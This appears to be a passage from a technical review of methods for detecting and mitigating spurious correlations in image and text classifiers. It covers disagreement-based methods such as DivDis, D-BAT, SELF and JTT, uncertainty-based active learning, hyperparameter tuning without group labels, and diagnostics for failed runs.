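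LaBonte and colleagues say that DivDis and D-BAT do worse than their method, SELF, when the shortcut is not completely correlated with the label. DivDis's lower worst-group accuracies on the original Waterbirds and CelebA fit this, although they come from a different study. All four of SELF's training sets contained exceptions to the shortcut, so its results do not extend to complete correlation. Without such exceptions, the early and late versions of a network might both rely on the shortcut and seldom disagree.

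Disagreement also has an advantage over JTT's approach of selecting the examples that a network gets wrong, which include the hardest and the mislabelled ones. JTT also assumes that the early network relies more on the shortcut than the final one does. On CivilComments the reverse happened, and worst-group accuracy fell during training. Disagreement can find exceptions to the shortcut whichever network relies on it more, and LaBonte and colleagues prove this for a simplified linear model.

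Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, use disagreement between a model and the given labels. They first train a network to exaggerate the shortcut, using the same loss with which Liu and colleagues limited the influence of wrong pseudo-labels. Here it limits the influence of the exceptions. A second network then starts from the first one's weights and trains on examples drawn with probability proportional to

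1 − *p*<sub>biased</sub>(*y*|*x*),

where *p*<sub>biased</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the biased network gives to the correct label. If this is 0.99 for a cow on grass and 0.05 for a cow on sand, training uses the cow on sand 95 times as often.

On BFFHQ, where the network predicts age and only 0.5% of the training portraits contradict the gender shortcut, accuracy on such exceptions rose from 55.9% to 76.8%. Random changes to the images accounted for 13 points of this gain, probably because repeating the same few exceptions adds no variety. On a set of action photographs with no training exceptions, accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 66.1%, which is within the variation between runs. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on how well the biased network captures the shortcut.

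*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* finds that common scores for choosing informative training examples mostly reflect the spurious feature, so they are poor measures of how hard the true feature is to learn. The paper scores the two features separately and reports that ordinary training on as little as 10% of the data then outperforms leading alternatives.

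### Can one network's uncertainty do the same?

A second model would be unnecessary if the first were least confident about the exceptions. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when trained on examples they were uncertain about. These examples often had unusual features, such as atypical backgrounds. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse.

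Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Learning of Robust Models* that a search for uncertain images can miss a network's mistakes, because a network that uses the background can be confidently wrong about a cow on sand. They instead average uncertainty over the images from each source, such as a hospital or region, and request more labels from the source with the highest average.

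| Labels chosen by | Coloured digits, 60% in worst group | Coloured digits, 70% | Camelyon17, 90% at worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain source | 67 | 106 | 66 |
| Equal numbers from each source | 257 | 360 | 464 |
| Most uncertain images | 350 | 736 | 370 |
| Random choice | not reached | not reached | not reached |

The table shows how many labels each selection rule needed to reach a given accuracy. Choosing uncertain images still beat choosing at random, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Chew and Wang's experiments, too, 30–54% of the examples chosen by three informed selection rules were exceptions, compared with 3.6% of those chosen at random. A single network's uncertainty is a reasonable starting point, but it misses the confident mistakes that a network that learned a different rule could expose.

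The advantage of source-level selection shrinks when every source contains a similar mixture of images. It was also small on CelebA, probably because hair colour, the true feature in that version, is easier to learn than gender.

### Tuning without group labels

Before choosing a head, the user also has to set the weights of the disagreement and class-proportion terms in DivDis's loss. Most methods for spurious features use group labels to tune their own hyperparameters, so someone must already know the shortcut.

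Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with a grid of settings and compared three measures: average accuracy on held-out labelled data, average accuracy on the target data, and worst-group accuracy on the target data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the three measures rose and fell together. Lee and colleagues conclude that held-out labelled data are enough to tune DivDis, without labels from the target data. Even with the best settings, DivDis did much worse than JTT on the original CelebA.

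Under complete correlation, this test can detect only some bad settings. Held-out accuracy falls if the disagreement weight is so high that the heads no longer fit the labels, but with a weight of zero, both heads can use the background and still score 100%. Among settings with equally good held-out accuracy, it makes sense to prefer one whose heads also disagree on the unlabelled images, and to confirm the choice with a few labels.

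Some later methods need little or no group information. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF still worked when they tuned it with only 1% of the group labels in their validation set. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) sorts the training examples into majority and minority groups and uses no group labels, even for validation. It reports worst-group accuracies similar to or better than those of Group DRO and DFR on image and text benchmarks.

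Copying settings or methods from a benchmark is riskier. Bell and colleagues compared methods' worst-group accuracies across benchmarks and found that results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA, and negatively with those on NICO++, another image benchmark.

### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Disagreement can also help to detect unfamiliar images, as D-BAT's ensembles showed. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) studied when this works. They split the entropy of an ensemble's average prediction into the average entropy of the members' own predictions and a remainder that measures how much the members disagree.

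If one head is 99% confident that an image shows a cow and the other is 99% confident that it shows a camel, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.92 bits is disagreement. If both heads give each animal a probability of one half on a second image, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it is disagreement. Only a label for the first image helps to choose between the heads.

Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three groups. In some or all of the training images, a colour matched the group. The team then tested the networks on colourless zeros, which were absent from training. When the colour matched the group in at least 95% of the training images, the networks in an ensemble often gave conflicting answers with almost full confidence. When they were trained without the colours, confidence and disagreement varied from image to image, and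 complete disagreement was rare.

Confident disagreement can therefore be a sign that a shortcut influenced training, but it does not show that any member has learned the true feature. When colour predicted every training label, the ensembles classified only 41% of colourless digits from 1 to 9 correctly, compared with 97% for ensembles trained without the shortcut. Random guessing would get about 33% right. The members had probably all learned to use colour and gave arbitrary answers when it was missing.

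Agreement can be just as misleading. In another version, the shortcut was a coloured pixel in the corner of every training image. The members agreed more as training continued, but their accuracy on digits without the pixel was only 68%.

### Signs of failure

If two heads agree on almost every unlabelled image, there may have been too few exceptions to separate them, the pressure to disagree may have been too weak, or only one rule may fit the labels well. A dozen new photographs of cows on sand can help to distinguish these cases. If both heads call the cows camels, both use the background. If both are right, the shortcut may not be a problem. If they disagree, the original collection probably had too few exceptions to reveal the difference.

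Two heads that disagree on every unlabelled image may be using the same feature in opposite ways. But a correct pair, with one head using the animal and the other the background, will also disagree on every image if all of them contradict the shortcut. To tell the two cases apart, the user can photograph a cow on grass with the camera that took the unlabelled images. The heads in a correct pair will both predict "cow", while opposite heads will still disagree.

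Heads can also disagree because of noise, for no consistent reason. In a two-class task, each head is then right on about half of the disputed images. Labeling 20 of these images, chosen at random, gives an estimate of each head's accuracy with a standard error of at most 11 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 50% from 90%.

A result near 50% can also mean that one head follows a consistent but irrelevant rule. Retraining both heads from a new random seed can help distinguish this from noise. If the new pair disagrees on largely the same images, a consistent rule is more likely, and a different pretrained network or different unlabelled images may help. If the disputed images change completely, the disagreement is probably noise, and a lower disagreement weight is worth trying first.

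The chosen model may have good average accuracy but poor worst-group accuracy because it still uses the shortcut, which is the usual explanation, or because one class is rare. If it recognises waterbirds on water but not on land, the background is the likely cause. If it misses waterbirds on both, the cause may be a shortage of waterbirds in the training data, and balancing the classes can then help a lot. Across the four datasets that LaBonte and colleagues studied, retraining the last layer without group labels achieved 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy with balanced classes, but only 76% without balancing.

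Measuring worst-group accuracy takes more labels than choosing a head. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA test set, so a random sample of 1,000 portraits would include about nine. Even with all 180 blond men in the test set, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so differences of a few points between methods may be due to chance. The final check also needs new images, because a head's accuracy on the few labelled images used to choose it will tend to be higher than its accuracy on other images.
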